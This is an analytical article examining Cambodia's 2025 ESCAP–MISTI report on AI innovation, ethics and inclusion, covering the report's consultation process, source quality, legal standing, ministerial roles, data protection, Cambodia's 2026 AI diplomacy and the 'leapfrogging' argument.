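# Cambodia's 2026 report with UN-ESCAP on AI governance, ethics and inclusion

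## The report, its authors and how it was made

*Artificial Intelligence: Empowering Innovation, Ethics and Inclusion in Cambodia* (2025) is a 69-page study of Cambodia's capacity to research and use artificial intelligence. The United Nations Economic and Social Commission for Asia and the Pacific (ESCAP) produced it jointly with Cambodia's science ministry, the Ministry of Industry, Science, Technology and Innovation (MISTI). ESCAP is a regional body of 53 member states that carries out research and gives governments technical advice. Much of the report concerns AI governance, meaning the laws, institutions, standards and practices that determine how people build and use AI and who is responsible for the harm it causes. The report ends with ten non-binding recommendations.

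Cambodia is a lower-middle-income country that expects to leave the UN's group of least developed countries, which receive trade and aid advantages, by 2029. The government wants Cambodia to become a high-income country by 2050. In 2023, about 60.7 per cent of the population used the internet.

### The launch

The science ministry presented the report on 7 April 2026 at a workshop at the ministry in Phnom Penh. According to MISTI (2026), officials, researchers, development partners and company representatives met to discuss how to move from policy to implementation. The minister, Hem Vanndy, told them that AI gave Cambodia a rare chance to "leapfrog" stages of development, skipping steps that richer countries had to take. He named innovation, ethics and inclusion as three pillars. He argued that ethics does not hold innovation back, because innovation without it would be neither legitimate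 nor lasting. Jonathan Tsuen Yip Wong, who heads ESCAP's work on innovation, enterprise and investment, warned that many people and whole countries are falling behind as AI spreads. He wanted government, universities, firms and development partners to work out policy together.

The ministry announced the report as a strategic framework for AI governance. The news agency Xinhua repeated the phrase, as in The Star's *Cambodia launches AI report to guide innovation, ethics, inclusion* (2026), and readers could easily have concluded that Cambodia had adopted a policy. The report's executive summary uses the term "strategic blueprint", while the section on method uses the plainer "foundational analysis", which fits most of the text better.

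The report was also some months old when it was launched. It carries a 2025 copyright, and several footnotes cite websites visited on 22 and 23 November 2025, more than four months before the launch. Its opening chapter on the technology therefore describes AI as it was in 2025.

### Authors and contents

Rafael Torquato Cruz of ESCAP and Pagnarith Srun, deputy director general of the science ministry's department for science, technology and innovation, wrote the report. Senior people from both institutions supervised them, including Seingheng Hul, an under secretary of state at the ministry. The authors thank eight reviewers: an ESCAP economist who was also one of the supervisors, two senior ministry officials, a freelance consultant on digital transformation and four university students. The report carries the UN's usual disclaimer that the views are the authors' own, but almost everyone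 with a say over the text worked for ESCAP or the ministry, and the reviewers included no established researcher from outside the two institutions.

That closeness matters because the two institutions are part of the report's subject, and Torquato Cruz and Srun measure Cambodia against plans that their employers helped to write. MISTI, created in March 2020, is responsible for industrial policy, small firms, intellectual property and measurement standards. It also runs a high-performance computing platform for researchers and serves as secretariat to the National Council of Science, Technology and Innovation, an interministerial body chaired by MISTI's minister. The telecommunications ministry, not MISTI, coordinates the drafting of the national AI strategy. ESCAP had already helped to prepare Cambodia's science policy for 2020–2030, its implementation roadmap and the National Research Agenda,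 a list of eight research missions.

They criticize the ministry and the council, writing that both lack technical staff and still have trouble coordinating older, more established ministries. Elsewhere their independence is less clear. Their history of AI in Cambodia begins with two 2007 papers on recycling industrial water, and Hul is the first author of both. They call the ministry's computing platform a proven national asset, but in their section on computing they give little evidence of its use beyond saying that it can support several machine-learning projects at once.

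The report has five chapters and an annex. Chapter 1 introduces AI, the policies of neighbouring countries and the method. Chapter 2, by far the longest at 24 pages, is an inventory of ministries, firms, universities, foreign partners, infrastructure, data and skills. It ends with five weaknesses: scattered governance, poor links between research and business, little money, little data in Khmer and too few trained people. Chapter 3 covers possible economic uses of AI, first through the idea of leapfrogging, then through each mission in the National Research Agenda, and finally in small firms and public services. Chapter 4 covers the risks of AI, Buddhist ethics and inclusion. At nine pages, it is short for a chapter on two of the minister's three pillars. Chapter 5 contains the recommendations, and the annex lists the organisations that took part in the consultation.

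### Twelve sessions

Most of the original material came from that consultation, the Community of Practice on Artificial Intelligence (COPAI). *Applying an Inclusive Lens to Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (Torquato Cruz, 2025), an ESCAP policy brief about it, traces COPAI to October 2024, when the science ministry formally asked ESCAP to help gather evidence for AI policy. ESCAP's innovation team provided seed funding. From late 2024 to mid-2025 the organisers held twelve online and hybrid sessions, which they called hubs, so that people outside the capital could join.

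In the first session, ministry officials agreed on the purpose of an "AI strategy blueprint". The second session produced a short prototype of the blueprint, and the third produced a vision of Cambodia's aims for AI up to 2030. Experts commented on the draft in the fourth. The organisers then turned to separate themes: young people, the country's preparation for AI, Buddhism, private firms and start-ups, research, training, cooperation within the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), and inclusion.

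Torquato Cruz and Srun describe the approach as prototyping. The organisers start with a rough version, show it to people and revise it. This is quick and gives participants something definite to disagree with. However, people who join later respond to an agenda that others have set.

A national forum on 10 March 2025 was probably the sixth session, since its title and purpose match. *Cambodia Prepares to Harness Potential, Mitigate Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the state news agency AKP, reports that about 200 people from ministries, universities and business attended. Hem Vanndy told them that AI should neither run in anarchy nor face needless restrictions. The agency also reported that the science ministry was developing a national AI strategy through COPAI, and listed eight areas for its first phase: productivity, research, human capital, digital infrastructure, international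 cooperation, the public sector, AI literacy and inclusive innovation.

Eight of the ten recommendations in the finished report correspond to those eight areas. The other two concern ethical principles and open, verifiable AI. The later sessions may well have changed the content under each heading, and the session on Buddhism very likely contributed to the recommendation on ethics. But the eight areas were already in place by March 2025, with half of the consultation still to come if the forum was the sixth session.

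COPAI ran a small AI Innovation Lab alongside the sessions. Torquato Cruz (2025) explains in *An AI-ready workforce in APAC is critical* that students, policymakers and experts received remote access to the ministry's computing platform. The volunteers used it to run compact, freely available language models, showing that such models work on modest equipment. Torquato Cruz writes in the policy brief that the experience was arguably more valuable than the product. The report recommends copying the lab at universities because of its success. Both judgements come from someone who ran the programme, since Torquato Cruz was COPAI's community manager, and neither text offers test results or a comparison with students who did not take part.

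### Sorting the material

The organisers recorded and transcribed the sessions, and the authors added interviews and desk research covering national policies, publications of international organisations, academic work and news articles. They started from two earlier studies, one of Cambodia's innovation system, published by ESCAP and the science ministry in 2021, and the ministry's own 2023 survey of AI in the country. The new report therefore continues the work of the same two institutions, and an error in the older studies could pass into it unnoticed.

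The authors organized this material using a framework that economists call the national innovation system. In this framework, a country's ability to innovate depends on the strength of its firms, universities, public laboratories, investors, regulators and civic groups, and on the connections between them. An analyst lists these actors and the rules they work under, follows how knowledge, skilled people, money and data move between them, and looks for where that movement stops. Torquato Cruz and Srun took their diagram of such a system from a 2001 evaluation of Norway's research council. In Cambodia they found universities teaching AI and firms interested in using it, but few patents and little venture capital, and concluded that research seldom reaches the market.

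The framework suits a first survey of a scattered field, but it has no threshold at which a link counts as weak and no rule for deciding which broken link to fix first. The report therefore presents the five weaknesses it identifies as a set in which each makes the others worse. To examine who benefits, the report also uses ESCAP's guidelines on inclusive technology policy. According to ESCAP's announcement of the last session, *Integrating an Inclusive Lens into AI Innovation*, the guidelines cover whether AI initiatives aim at more than growth, whose needs they meet, who takes part and who sets the priorities.

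### Who took part and who did not

Sources differ on the number of participants. ESCAP gives about 150 people over the twelve sessions, while Torquato Cruz, in the policy brief, credits roughly 60 contributors with shaping the study. The state agency estimated that the March forum alone drew 200, and ESCAP planned the twelfth session for 30 to 40. Neither publication includes a counting method, but the figures are consistent if 60 people did most of the work, 150 came to at least one working session and the forum's audience was not counted.

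The organisers wanted women to make up 40 per cent of participants. The section on method gives this target but not the share reached. A remark from the time suggests that meeting the target was not easy. Jo Scheuer, the UN's resident coordinator in Cambodia, spoke at the March forum two days after International Women's Day. In the published text of his speech, *Workshop on "Prepare Cambodia for Artificial Intelligence"*, he departs from his script to say that the audience should be closer to half women and half men.

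The annex contains 58 organisations, of which 38 are Cambodian. Those 38 are made up as follows:

- 16 ministries and other state bodies;
- 11 universities and colleges;
- 11 companies, start-ups, training providers and civic groups.

The foreign participants include AI Singapore (the country's national AI programme), the United Kingdom's National Physical Laboratory, UN Women, several universities and a Buddhist monastery in Australia. An organisation was listed if one representative attended one session, gave a talk, volunteered or was interviewed, so its listing does not indicate whether it agreed with the result.

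The list of participants has considerable gaps. The ministries of health, education, environment, and economy and finance are missing, although the report proposes AI for hospitals and schools, warns about the water and power that data centres use, and describes the finance ministry's support as necessary for any serious spending. (The finance ministry's Techo Startup Center did take part.) The list includes the ministries of interior and defence but not the Cambodian Center for Human Rights, which the report names as a possible watchdog over the misuse of surveillance technology. The Cambodian Disabled People's Organization, the open-data group Open Development Cambodia and the main federation of small-business associations are also absent, although the report describes each as a voice for people whom AI policy might overlook. No trade union or farmers' association is listed.

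The report includes information from an interview with VP.Start Technology, a Cambodian maker of equipment for electricity grids, but the annex does not list the company. Other organisations missing from the list might also have been consulted. One such omission is not enough to explain the absence of four ministries, however, and if the health ministry did contribute, the public has no way of knowing.

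### The quality of the sources

Torquato Cruz and Srun acknowledge that Cambodia has few statistics of any kind on AI, which is their main difficulty. They therefore rely on consultations, expert opinion, general figures on science and digital access, and comparisons with other countries. This is a fair approach where data do not exist, but it puts more weight on the figures they do use, which are uneven.

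Some of the report's figures are old. The share of research spending that came from abroad, about 35 per cent, dates from 2015. The share of university staff with a doctorate, 3 per cent, dates from 2015–2016, before several of the AI programmes that the report describes had opened. The general picture is probably still right, since a country does not train a large body of researchers in ten years on a research budget of 0.09 per cent of GDP, the figure for 2022. But a minister could not use these two older figures to judge how large the shortage is today.

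The regional figures have a worse problem, because their sources are older than the text suggests. The authors write in the present tense that 80 per cent of ASEAN's businesses are in the early stages of adopting AI and that AI could add 1 trillion dollars to the region's output by 2030. Both figures come from an October 2020 study by the consultancy Kearney, two years before ChatGPT. The policy brief and the state agency's story about the March forum repeat the forecast. The authors also write that six of ten ASEAN countries had national AI strategies "as of 2025", but cite a publication from 2023. They give a total for venture investment in 2024, but the only footnote in that passage is to the same 2023 publication.

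Some figures also conflict. Internet use is 60.7 per cent in one chapter and more than two thirds of the population in another, because the authors drew on different sources. Cambodia ranks 132nd in a UN agency's cybersecurity index, out of 182 countries according to the report and 194 according to the policy brief. Neither discrepancy changes an argument, but they suggest that nobody checked the numbers against each other before printing.

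Some of the report's evidence about what AI can do comes from parties with an interest in the answer. The report relies on a page from BytePlus, a company that sells AI and cloud services, for the statement that AI can balance electricity loads, prevent outages and cut losses. Its source for an estimate that AI can improve forecasts of renewable power by up to 31 per cent appears, from the file name, to be a display banner from the research project concerned. The claims may well be sound, since independent engineering studies of both subjects exist, but readers cannot judge from these sources whether the gains would occur on Cambodia's grid.

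At least ten links in the footnotes carry a tag that ChatGPT adds to links in its answers so that websites can count the traffic from it. The tag shows that somebody reached the page through ChatGPT before copying its address, but not who wrote the sentence that the footnote supports. Most of the tagged links go to ordinary sources such as the Khmer Times, Xinhua and the agricultural research network CGIAR. It is reasonable to worry about how sources were selected, because a chatbot picks a handful of pages out of many, and the authors do not mention one when they describe their desk research, which they call systematic.

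### What a consultation can establish

The interviews and sessions provided evidence that nobody else had. This evidence is good for some purposes, such as learning what stands in an institution's way, because the people who run it know. When staff building Cambodia's computing infrastructure report that they cannot buy advanced chips directly from the main suppliers, they are describing their own attempts. The Royal University of Phnom Penh said it had moved the fourth year of some technology degrees to the evening because so many students already had jobs, a specific claim that could be checked with a telephone call. Interviews with companies also revealed technical problems that the university's new incubation centre had the equipment to solve, so the organisers could put the two sides in touch.

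Such testimony is weaker support for claims about the whole country. Unnamed people with experience of several universities told the authors that computer science courses favour web and mobile development over mathematics and algorithms. From this, the authors conclude that there is a "foundational misunderstanding" of the subject in the national curriculum. That may be true, but they present no comparison of course syllabuses, which would settle it, and the ministry that sets standards for universities is among those missing from the annex. They also claim, again without broader evidence, that Cambodian investors treat whatever the law does not expressly allow as forbidden. A survey of investors could show whether this attitude is common or the claim reflects the experience of a few founders who failed to raise money.

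Even the survey figures the authors borrow have this weakness. They come from a series of AI workshops in three cities, where 84 per cent of the students and 67 per cent of the teachers already used generative AI. People who sign up for an AI workshop are more likely than their neighbours to have tried it, so the figures describe only those who attended. More than 95 per cent of participants felt more confident after four hours of training, which the authors take as a sign that short courses can be highly effective. But confidence is easy to raise, and the organisers would have had to test whether participants could now spot a false answer from a chatbot, which was the students' main worry.

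## What authority the report has over AI in Cambodia

The report has no legal authority, so ministries do not have to carry out its recommendations, companies do not have to follow its ethical principles, and courts could not enforce them. It can influence policy only if policymakers choose to use it, and most decisions about AI belong to a ministry that did not produce the report.

### Study, strategy, guideline and law

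News coverage of the launch conflated several kinds of document that governments normally keep separate. A study describes a situation and recommends action. A national strategy sets out what a government intends to do, usually with goals, dates and responsible ministries. An ethics guideline describes how developers and users ought to behave, and is voluntary unless a contract or regulation makes it compulsory. A law creates rights and duties that courts and regulators can enforce.

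| Document | Who issues it | What happens if someone ignores it | Cambodia's position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Researchers, a ministry or an international body | Nothing | The report, launched in April |
| National AI strategy | The government | Political pressure, perhaps a lost budget | Not yet adopted in July |
| Ethics guideline | A government or an international body | Usually nothing | UN and ASEAN texts exist; the report proposes a national one |
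| Law | Parliament | Fines, official orders or court cases | No general AI law; the data protection law was still a draft in August |

The report's own text places it in the first row. Because of the UN's disclaimer, nobody can cite the recommendations as a UN position, although ESCAP may well agree with them. The report is also not an act of the Cambodian government. The government created the science ministry and the national science council by royal decrees, which the report cites by number, but the report itself has only a UN publication code.

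The recommendations also suggest that the report does not itself provide a national strategy or an AI ethics framework. The report says Cambodia needs a national strategy and calls on it to "formulate and adopt" a national AI ethics framework. It also says Cambodia lacks formal arrangements for putting ethical principles into practice.

A study can still have considerable influence. Small drafting teams borrow from existing texts, and foreign donors like to fund needs that a ministry has already identified. ESCAP's earlier work in Cambodia, for example, supported the roadmap that turned the government's 2019 science policy into a programme. Science policy was the science ministry's own responsibility, but to get the new recommendations into the AI strategy, it has to persuade another ministry to accept them.

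### Who holds power over AI

The science ministry and the National Council of Science, Technology and Innovation lead on research and innovation. The council oversees the national science policy and advises on technologies, such as AI, that concern several ministries. The ministry can support start-ups with grants and investment through an agency called Khmer Enterprise, and it is preparing a technology transfer law meant to help public laboratories and companies turn research into products. The ministry's patent office and measurement centre could also affect how people develop and test AI. These roles do not give either body general authority over how banks, hospitals or police forces use AI.

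The telecommunications ministry (MPTC) comes closer to having one. It coordinates the national AI strategy, is building a national data centre and is preparing the data protection law. It works under the National Digital Economy and Society Council, which the prime minister chairs. One of the council's three committees, the Digital Government Committee, prepares and monitors digital government policies and technical standards, and is responsible for information security, especially in the public sector.

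The Ministry of Economy and Finance controls the budget. Its minister also chairs the Supreme National Economic Council, which wrote the country's digital economy policy for 2021–2035. The ministry oversees a state bank for small businesses. It also leads a financial technology policy that covers AI in credit scoring and fraud detection, so Cambodian lenders may face financial rules on AI before any general ones.

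Research funding shows how much depends on the finance ministry. The government's science roadmap sets a target of raising public and private investment in science, technology and innovation to 1 per cent of GDP by 2030, with at least half of that from the state. In 2022, research spending was less than a tenth of the overall target. A new National Research Fund, which needs money from the finance ministry, is supposed to help. The report states in one passage that the government established the fund in 2025, but in another calls it a proposed fund.

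Other ministries have authority in their own fields. The health ministry is responsible for the safety of medical AI, the commerce ministry for consumer protection and the interior ministry for the police. Ministries sometimes share responsibility for a single system. CamDX, a data exchange platform, is on the telecommunications ministry's list of priorities, but a centre inside the finance ministry manages it.

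It has not always been clear which ministry was responsible for writing the AI strategy. In March 2025 the science ministry appeared to be developing one through COPAI, although it may have meant only that it was contributing to a wider effort. Responsibility was clearer by 2026, because the telecommunications minister, Chea Vandeth, was presenting the strategy abroad and signing international agreements on AI.

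### Does divided responsibility make Cambodia a "rule-taker"?

The report argues that spreading digital responsibilities across ministries makes Cambodia more likely to become a "rule-taker", a country that has to apply global standards even where they do not fit its values. The executive summary gives this argument only one sentence, but the reasoning seems to be that ministries that share a subject struggle to agree on a common policy, which leaves Cambodia with few rules of its own and no settled position to defend in international talks. Its companies and public bodies would then follow whatever rules arrive with foreign technology and trade agreements.

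A data protection law affects nearly every part of government, so any large ministry can slow it down. Two ministries that both expect to lead on AI may prepare competing plans, or each may wait for the other.

A country can still make rules when responsibility is divided. Viet Nam's 2021 AI strategy gave tasks to 17 ministries, as the authors mention, and its National Assembly passed an AI law in December 2025. Singapore, which has more influence on AI standards than any other country in the region, leaves AI in finance to its central bank and much of the rest to other agencies. In both countries, officials know which body leads on which question, and that seems to matter more than how many ministries take part.

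Cambodia's experience also suggests other causes. A single ministry leads on the data protection law, yet the law is late. The report describes shortages of specialist staff at the science ministry and its council, which would slow down a single authority too. Cambodia also has only about 17 million people and imports most of its AI, so it has little leverage over the companies that make it. A fully united government could write rules faster, but it would probably still take many of them from larger markets, because foreign suppliers design their products for those markets first.

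The argument about values is weaker still. The executive summary does not name a global standard that conflicts with Cambodian values, and a few paragraphs later it presents the country's Buddhist ethics as directly supporting the values in the main international AI frameworks. If that is right, Cambodia would give up little by adopting those frameworks. The worry makes more sense for technical standards and rules on cross-border data, where countries have different commercial interests. Even there, taking rules from others has advantages. A Cambodian exporter who meets a widely used standard can sell in several countries after one set of tests, and a small regulator saves years of drafting.

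The report proposes a high-level national AI task force. Cambodia already has two councils to coordinate ministries. The prime minister chairs one and is honorary chair of the other, and the telecommunications minister is a vice-chair of the science council. A third body with the same ministers would probably have the same difficulties unless the government gave it the power to settle disputes between ministries or some say over the budget. It might be simpler for the prime minister to publish a short decision on which ministry decides what. For example, the telecommunications ministry could have the final word on general AI rules, and the science ministry on how to test AI systems.

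### The national strategy

Cambodia was still writing its AI strategy when the report came out. Lim (2026), in *Minister Shares Cambodia’s Digital Advancements at ATxSG 2026*, reported that at a meeting in Singapore in May, Chea Vandeth listed the "formulation" of a strategy among the country's initiatives. On 17 July the prime minister, Hun Manet, told a conference in Shanghai that Cambodia would soon adopt the strategy. According to AKP's *Cambodia Ready to Work with China and Global Partners* (2026), he said it aimed to raise productivity in basic sectors of the economy, improve quality of life, and achieve sustainable and inclusive growth. It is unclear whether the government adopted the strategy between then and early December.

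These aims closely resemble the report's, but almost any government would choose them, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the report influenced the strategy. The evidence would be stronger if the strategy included one of the report's more unusual proposals, such as using the national measurement centre to help verify AI systems.

### Data protection

The executive summary blames part of the uncertainty around AI on the "delayed implementation" of the Personal Data Protection Law. Cambodia had only a draft of this law, though the wording suggests that it already existed and officials had been slow to apply it. The telecommunications ministry held a workshop on 5 August 2026 with people from ministries, companies, universities and civic groups to check the text and collect comments before the draft continued through the legal procedure, according to a Khmer-language AKP report (2026).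 Such a draft normally still needs approval from the cabinet, the National Assembly and the Senate, and then a royal signature.

Kong Phallack, a secretary of state at the ministry, told the workshop that data protection is a foundation for responsible AI as well as a safeguard for privacy. For example, a hospital that wants to train a model on its patients' X-rays needs to know whether patients must consent, whether it may send the images to a cloud service abroad, and whom it must tell if someone steals them. Without a general data protection law, the hospital's lawyers have to guess, and a cautious hospital may leave its data unused while a careless one goes ahead.

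Cambodia has no general law on when organisations may collect and reuse personal data, but its 2019 law on electronic commerce requires those who store personal information electronically to protect it. The report therefore exaggerates slightly when it calls the present situation a "legal vacuum".

A programme manager from the European Union's delegation and Kong Phallack chaired the August workshop. Foreign rules often reach smaller countries this way, through advice and funding while a law is still being drafted. If the Cambodian law turns out to resemble the European one, this kind of involvement will be a bigger reason than disagreement between ministries.

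### Cybersecurity and cybercrime

Hun Manet also said in July that Cambodia was finalising a cybersecurity law. Such laws usually require the operators of important computer systems to protect them and report attacks. The interior ministry began work in the early 2010s on a separate cybercrime bill, a type of law that defines offences and gives investigators powers. Rights groups objected to leaked drafts because the bill could have been used against government critics.

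Cambodia has moved faster against online fraud, which criminal groups run on a large scale from compounds in the country and elsewhere in the region. AKP's *Cambodia Expands Digital Evidence Sharing in Global Crackdown on Tech Fraud* (2026) reports that by September the country had enacted a legal framework against online scams and signed the UN Convention against Cybercrime. Keo Vanthan, a secretary of state at the interior ministry, said that the authorities were exchanging information and analysing digital evidence with other countries. A treaty normally binds a country only after ratification, but the interior ministry already has a new domestic law to work with, while the telecommunications ministry was still collecting comments on a draft law to protect personal data.

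The executive summary illustrates Cambodia's weak governance by saying it ranked 132nd out of 182 countries in the 2024 Global Cybersecurity Index, but that edition has no ranks. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that publishes the index, sorted countries into five tiers instead. The figure appears to come from the previous edition, for 2020, which ranked Cambodia 132nd. That edition covered 194 countries, but many shared a rank and the last place was 182nd, which would explain why the report and ESCAP's policy brief give different totals.

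The mistake could lead a minister to read the figure as a recent result, when it describes Cambodia before most of the policies in the report had taken effect. The index measures commitments, such as whether a country has laws, a response team and training programmes. It does not measure how often attacks succeed, and it does not cover AI.

### What the state may do with people's data

A data protection law usually limits companies. In Cambodia, whether it also limits the police and the security services is more disputed. The 2015 telecommunications law requires operators to give the telecommunications ministry data about their services. It also makes it an offence to listen secretly to private conversations unless a "legitimate authority" approves. Rights groups have objected that the law does not clearly require a judge's approval.

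In February 2021, the government issued a decree to send all internet traffic through a state-controlled National Internet Gateway. The decree allowed officials to have connections blocked on broad grounds, including social order and culture, and required the gateway's operators to keep traffic records for a year. Human Rights Watch and other groups warned that it would make surveillance and censorship much easier. The government said the gateway would protect national security and help it collect revenue, and denied that it was meant for spying on users. It postponed the gateway in February 2022, shortly before the start date.

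The police cannot break up a fraud network without seeing messages, payments and account records, and many victims would want them to look. But officials could also use that access to collect everyone's data or to search for critics. Requiring a judge to approve access to named accounts for a listed offence would make such misuse much harder, while still letting investigators pursue the scam compounds.

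AI increases the risk of data misuse because it can sort through records that no police force has the staff to read. In its account of the August workshop, the state agency does not say whether the draft law would bind state bodies or create an independent regulator. Those two provisions will show whether the law protects Cambodians from misuse of data by their government as well as by companies.

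### Voluntary guides and a binding law

Until Cambodia has its own rules, the most detailed guidance that applies to it comes from international bodies. UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which its member states adopted in 2021, covers subjects from privacy to the environment and opposes using AI for mass surveillance. UNESCO also offers countries an assessment of how ready they are to apply the Recommendation. Cambodia supported it as a member state, but a Cambodian citizen cannot rely on it in court, and UNESCO cannot punish a government that ignores it.

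ASEAN's Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, published in 2024, is mainly for organisations that develop or use AI. Its advice includes assigning responsibility inside the company and basing the level of human supervision on the harm a system could do. A second guide, from 2025, covers generative AI, including false answers, deepfakes and the copying of copyrighted works, and makes recommendations to governments. Both guides are voluntary. ASEAN's members range from Singapore to countries with hardly any AI industry, and they probably could not all have agreed quickly on a binding text.

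Cambodia has had some part in writing texts of this sort. Its science ministry coordinated the statement on AI that ASEAN's science ministers issued in Siem Reap in June 2024. This is some of the better evidence that Cambodia can help shape rules, not only take them from others, although a non-binding statement is easier to influence.

Viet Nam has gone further, with an AI law that came into force in March 2026. The law sorts AI systems into three levels of risk and requires providers to classify a system before putting it into use. High-risk systems must pass an assessment, and the authorities can penalise those who break the rules.

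Suppose a clinic uses software that misses a tumour. Under the UNESCO text, the clinic should be able to explain how it used the software and who was responsible. The ASEAN guide would advise it to keep a doctor involved in the decision. In Viet Nam, an official could also ask whether the provider had classified and tested the product as the law requires, and could act if it had not.

Cambodia may still be right not to copy Viet Nam's law yet. A law that requires assessments needs people who can carry them out, and Cambodia has few. Companies would fill in forms that nobody had the skill to check, or wait months for approval. A data protection law with a working regulator would cover many of the most likely harms from AI and give officials practice in enforcement. Specific rules for hospitals and lenders could follow. But if Cambodia waits, voluntary guidance could become a permanent substitute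 for law, because companies grow used to it and no ministry wants the work of replacing it.

### Cambodia's AI diplomacy in 2026

Cambodia was more visible in international talks on AI in 2026 than its unfinished rules at home would suggest. In July, the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, with more than 4,000 delegates from over 170 countries. AKP's *Geneva Global Dialogue* (2026) sets out the five points that Chea Vandeth presented there:

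- rules should let people benefit from AI and give them reason to trust it;
- regulators should identify risks before they cause harm;
- companies, universities, civic groups and citizens should help to make policy;
- countries should train regulators together, exchange information and keep track of incidents involving AI;
- global technology firms should cooperate openly with governments.

Few governments would object to the first three. The fourth is more demanding, because a country can share reports of AI incidents only if it collects them. Collecting them would be a useful early task for whichever Cambodian body takes charge, and would need no new law if reporting began with government departments. The fifth matters to Cambodia because, as a small market, it cannot easily compel a foreign AI company to hand over information about its products. It therefore has an interest in many countries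 making the same demand.

The visit also produced practical offers. According to AKP's *Cambodia Advances Digital Multilateralism through Regional and Global Partnerships* (2026), the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, invited Cambodia to present its state-backed verification platform on a UN portal and proposed that it co-chair the UN's Open Source Week in 2027. The head of the Digital Cooperation Organisation, an intergovernmental body for the digital economy, said the organisation intended to invite Cambodia to join.

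Cambodia made a larger commitment a week later, on 16 July, when Chea Vandeth signed the agreement in Shanghai that creates the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which China proposed and will host. AKP's *Cambodia Joins New World AI Alliance* (2026) counts Cambodia among 29 founding members. The organisation is meant to promote safe and fair AI through international cooperation and to support uses that contribute to sustainable development. That description includes no power to regulate companies, so members may receive training and technical help well before any rules.

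The next day, Hun Manet described Cambodia's approach as "inclusive neutrality". He said that AI should be a bridge between countries rather than divide them into rival camps, and that governance should respect national circumstances. Cambodia has remained open to other partners, although joining an organisation based in China is not obviously neutral. In May, Chea Vandeth had spoken at a meeting of ASEAN and United States ministers on AI and, as Lim reported, met representatives of Google and of Amazon's satellite internet business. The policy will be harder to maintain if China and the United States begin to promote incompatible technical standards, because a hospital or ministry would have to buy one system or the other.

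After signing the agreement, Cambodia still had to approve it to become a member. In November, China became the first of the then 38 founding members to approve it, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Russia's government accepted it the same month, according to Sputnik's *俄羅斯政府已批准關於成立世界人工智能合作組織的協定* (2026). In Cambodia, two National Assembly commissions fully supported the approval bill after questioning Chea Vandeth. The bill was then due to go to the Assembly's standing committee and then to a full Assembly vote, according to a Khmer-language article from the news outlet CEN (2026).

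The case for joining in the same article is that Cambodia would help shape AI governance from the beginning instead of only using the technology, which comes close to answering the "rule-taker" argument. A founding member has a better chance of being heard than a country that joins later. However, China has the headquarters, the money and the large AI companies, so Cambodia's delegates will have most effect on narrow subjects where they bring a worked-out proposal. AI for languages with little digital text, such as Khmer, would be a good subject, since many other members have the same problem.

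## Whether AI lets Cambodia skip stages of development

Hem Vanndy said at the launch that AI could help Cambodia "leapfrog", repeating the main economic argument of ESCAP's report. Leapfrogging means skipping an intermediate stage of technology or organisation. The usual example is a country that builds a mobile phone network without first running landlines to every village. In ordinary catching up, a country follows the route that richer countries took, but faster. Its manufacturers might buy second-hand machines, learn to run them and later buy better ones. In a 2001 study of Korean industry, the economists Keun Lee and Chaisung Lim also distinguished companies that skip a stage on the leaders' route from companies that find a route of their own.

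A country can skip a stage of development only if the next stage works without it. Mobile phones, for example, work without landlines but still need electricity. If AI works without the research budgets, specialists and digital records that Cambodia lacks, the country can start using it at once. Otherwise, Cambodia has to build them first or at the same time, and would be catching up in the ordinary way.

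### The KHQR payment code

The report's example of a successful leap is KHQR, a national standard for the QR codes that shoppers scan with their phones to pay. The National Bank of Cambodia, the central bank, launched it in July 2022. With KHQR, a shop can display one code and accept money from any participating bank or mobile wallet. According to ESCAP, by 2024–2025 people could pay this way at millions of places, dozens of institutions took part, and Cambodians could use the code in Singapore and Japan.

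Payment by printed code is a real case of leapfrogging. Card payments require a terminal and a card. Most Cambodian market traders never had a terminal, and the printed code meant they did not need one.

However, KHQR built on earlier payment services. The mobile money company Wing had operated since 2009, and in 2020 the central bank had launched Bakong, a system that moves money between banks and wallets. Customers also need an account before they can scan a KHQR code to pay. According to the report, KHQR enabled many Cambodians to "suddenly become part of the financial system", but the report does not estimate how many people opened their first account because of it.

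Payments are only partly comparable to AI. The central bank could set one standard for all the banks it supervises, while no Cambodian body has that kind of authority over AI. Both sides of a payment know within seconds whether it went through, but a farmer who follows bad advice from a chatbot may not find out until the harvest. Payment codes also become more useful as more shops accept them, an effect that is much weaker for a tool that reads X-rays.

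The comparison works best where AI could stand in for a service that people have never had, as KHQR did for card terminals. It also supports the report's lesson from KHQR that a common standard speeds up adoption. For AI, that would mean agreeing early on how hospitals format their records or how developers test a Khmer chatbot. This work is tedious but inexpensive, and it would help later projects.

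### Five reasons why AI might suit latecomers

The report gives five reasons why countries that start late could do well with AI. It is a general-purpose technology, it is mostly software, adapting it locally can be worth more than inventing it, it lets small teams do more, and the field is still changing.

A general-purpose technology, such as electricity or the computer, is useful in almost every industry, keeps improving and leads people to invent other things that depend on it. AI fits this definition well, and the report predicts that investment in it will raise productivity in farming, factories and services together. But earlier general-purpose technologies raised productivity slowly because their users had to change so much else. American factories began installing electric motors in the late nineteenth century, but the big gains in productivity came in the 1920s, after owners had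 reorganised their plants around them. In Cambodia, the equivalent changes would include computerising patient records and fitting sensors to machines.

Even if AI lets Cambodia skip a stage of development, the country may not catch up with others, because AI is a general-purpose technology that they can use too. If AI raised output per worker by a tenth in Cambodia and a fifth in Viet Nam, a neighbour that competes for the same factories, Cambodia would be better off but further behind Viet Nam.

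On software, the report argues that a trained model costs almost nothing to copy and that a start-up can rent computers instead of buying them. This lowers the cost of entry a great deal, but the report acknowledges that it also makes Cambodia dependent on a few foreign cloud companies. The report says less here about running costs, although a box elsewhere notes that running generative AI at scale can use as much energy as training it, or more. Students and small firms reported relying on free tools because they could not afford the paid versions, which are better. Many useful applications also need equipment, such as the sensors or meters that software needs to find leaks in a water network.

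Local adaptation is the most persuasive of the five reasons. A model trained on Cambodian soils, infections or speech may be more useful in Cambodia than a more capable one trained elsewhere. The report says that local farming models can far exceed the accuracy of generic global ones, but it cites no test that compared the two. Adaptation also requires local data, which is scarce, especially in Khmer. The advantage may not last, because a company could spend a year adapting a model to answer Khmer questions about crops and then find that the next general model answers them equally well.

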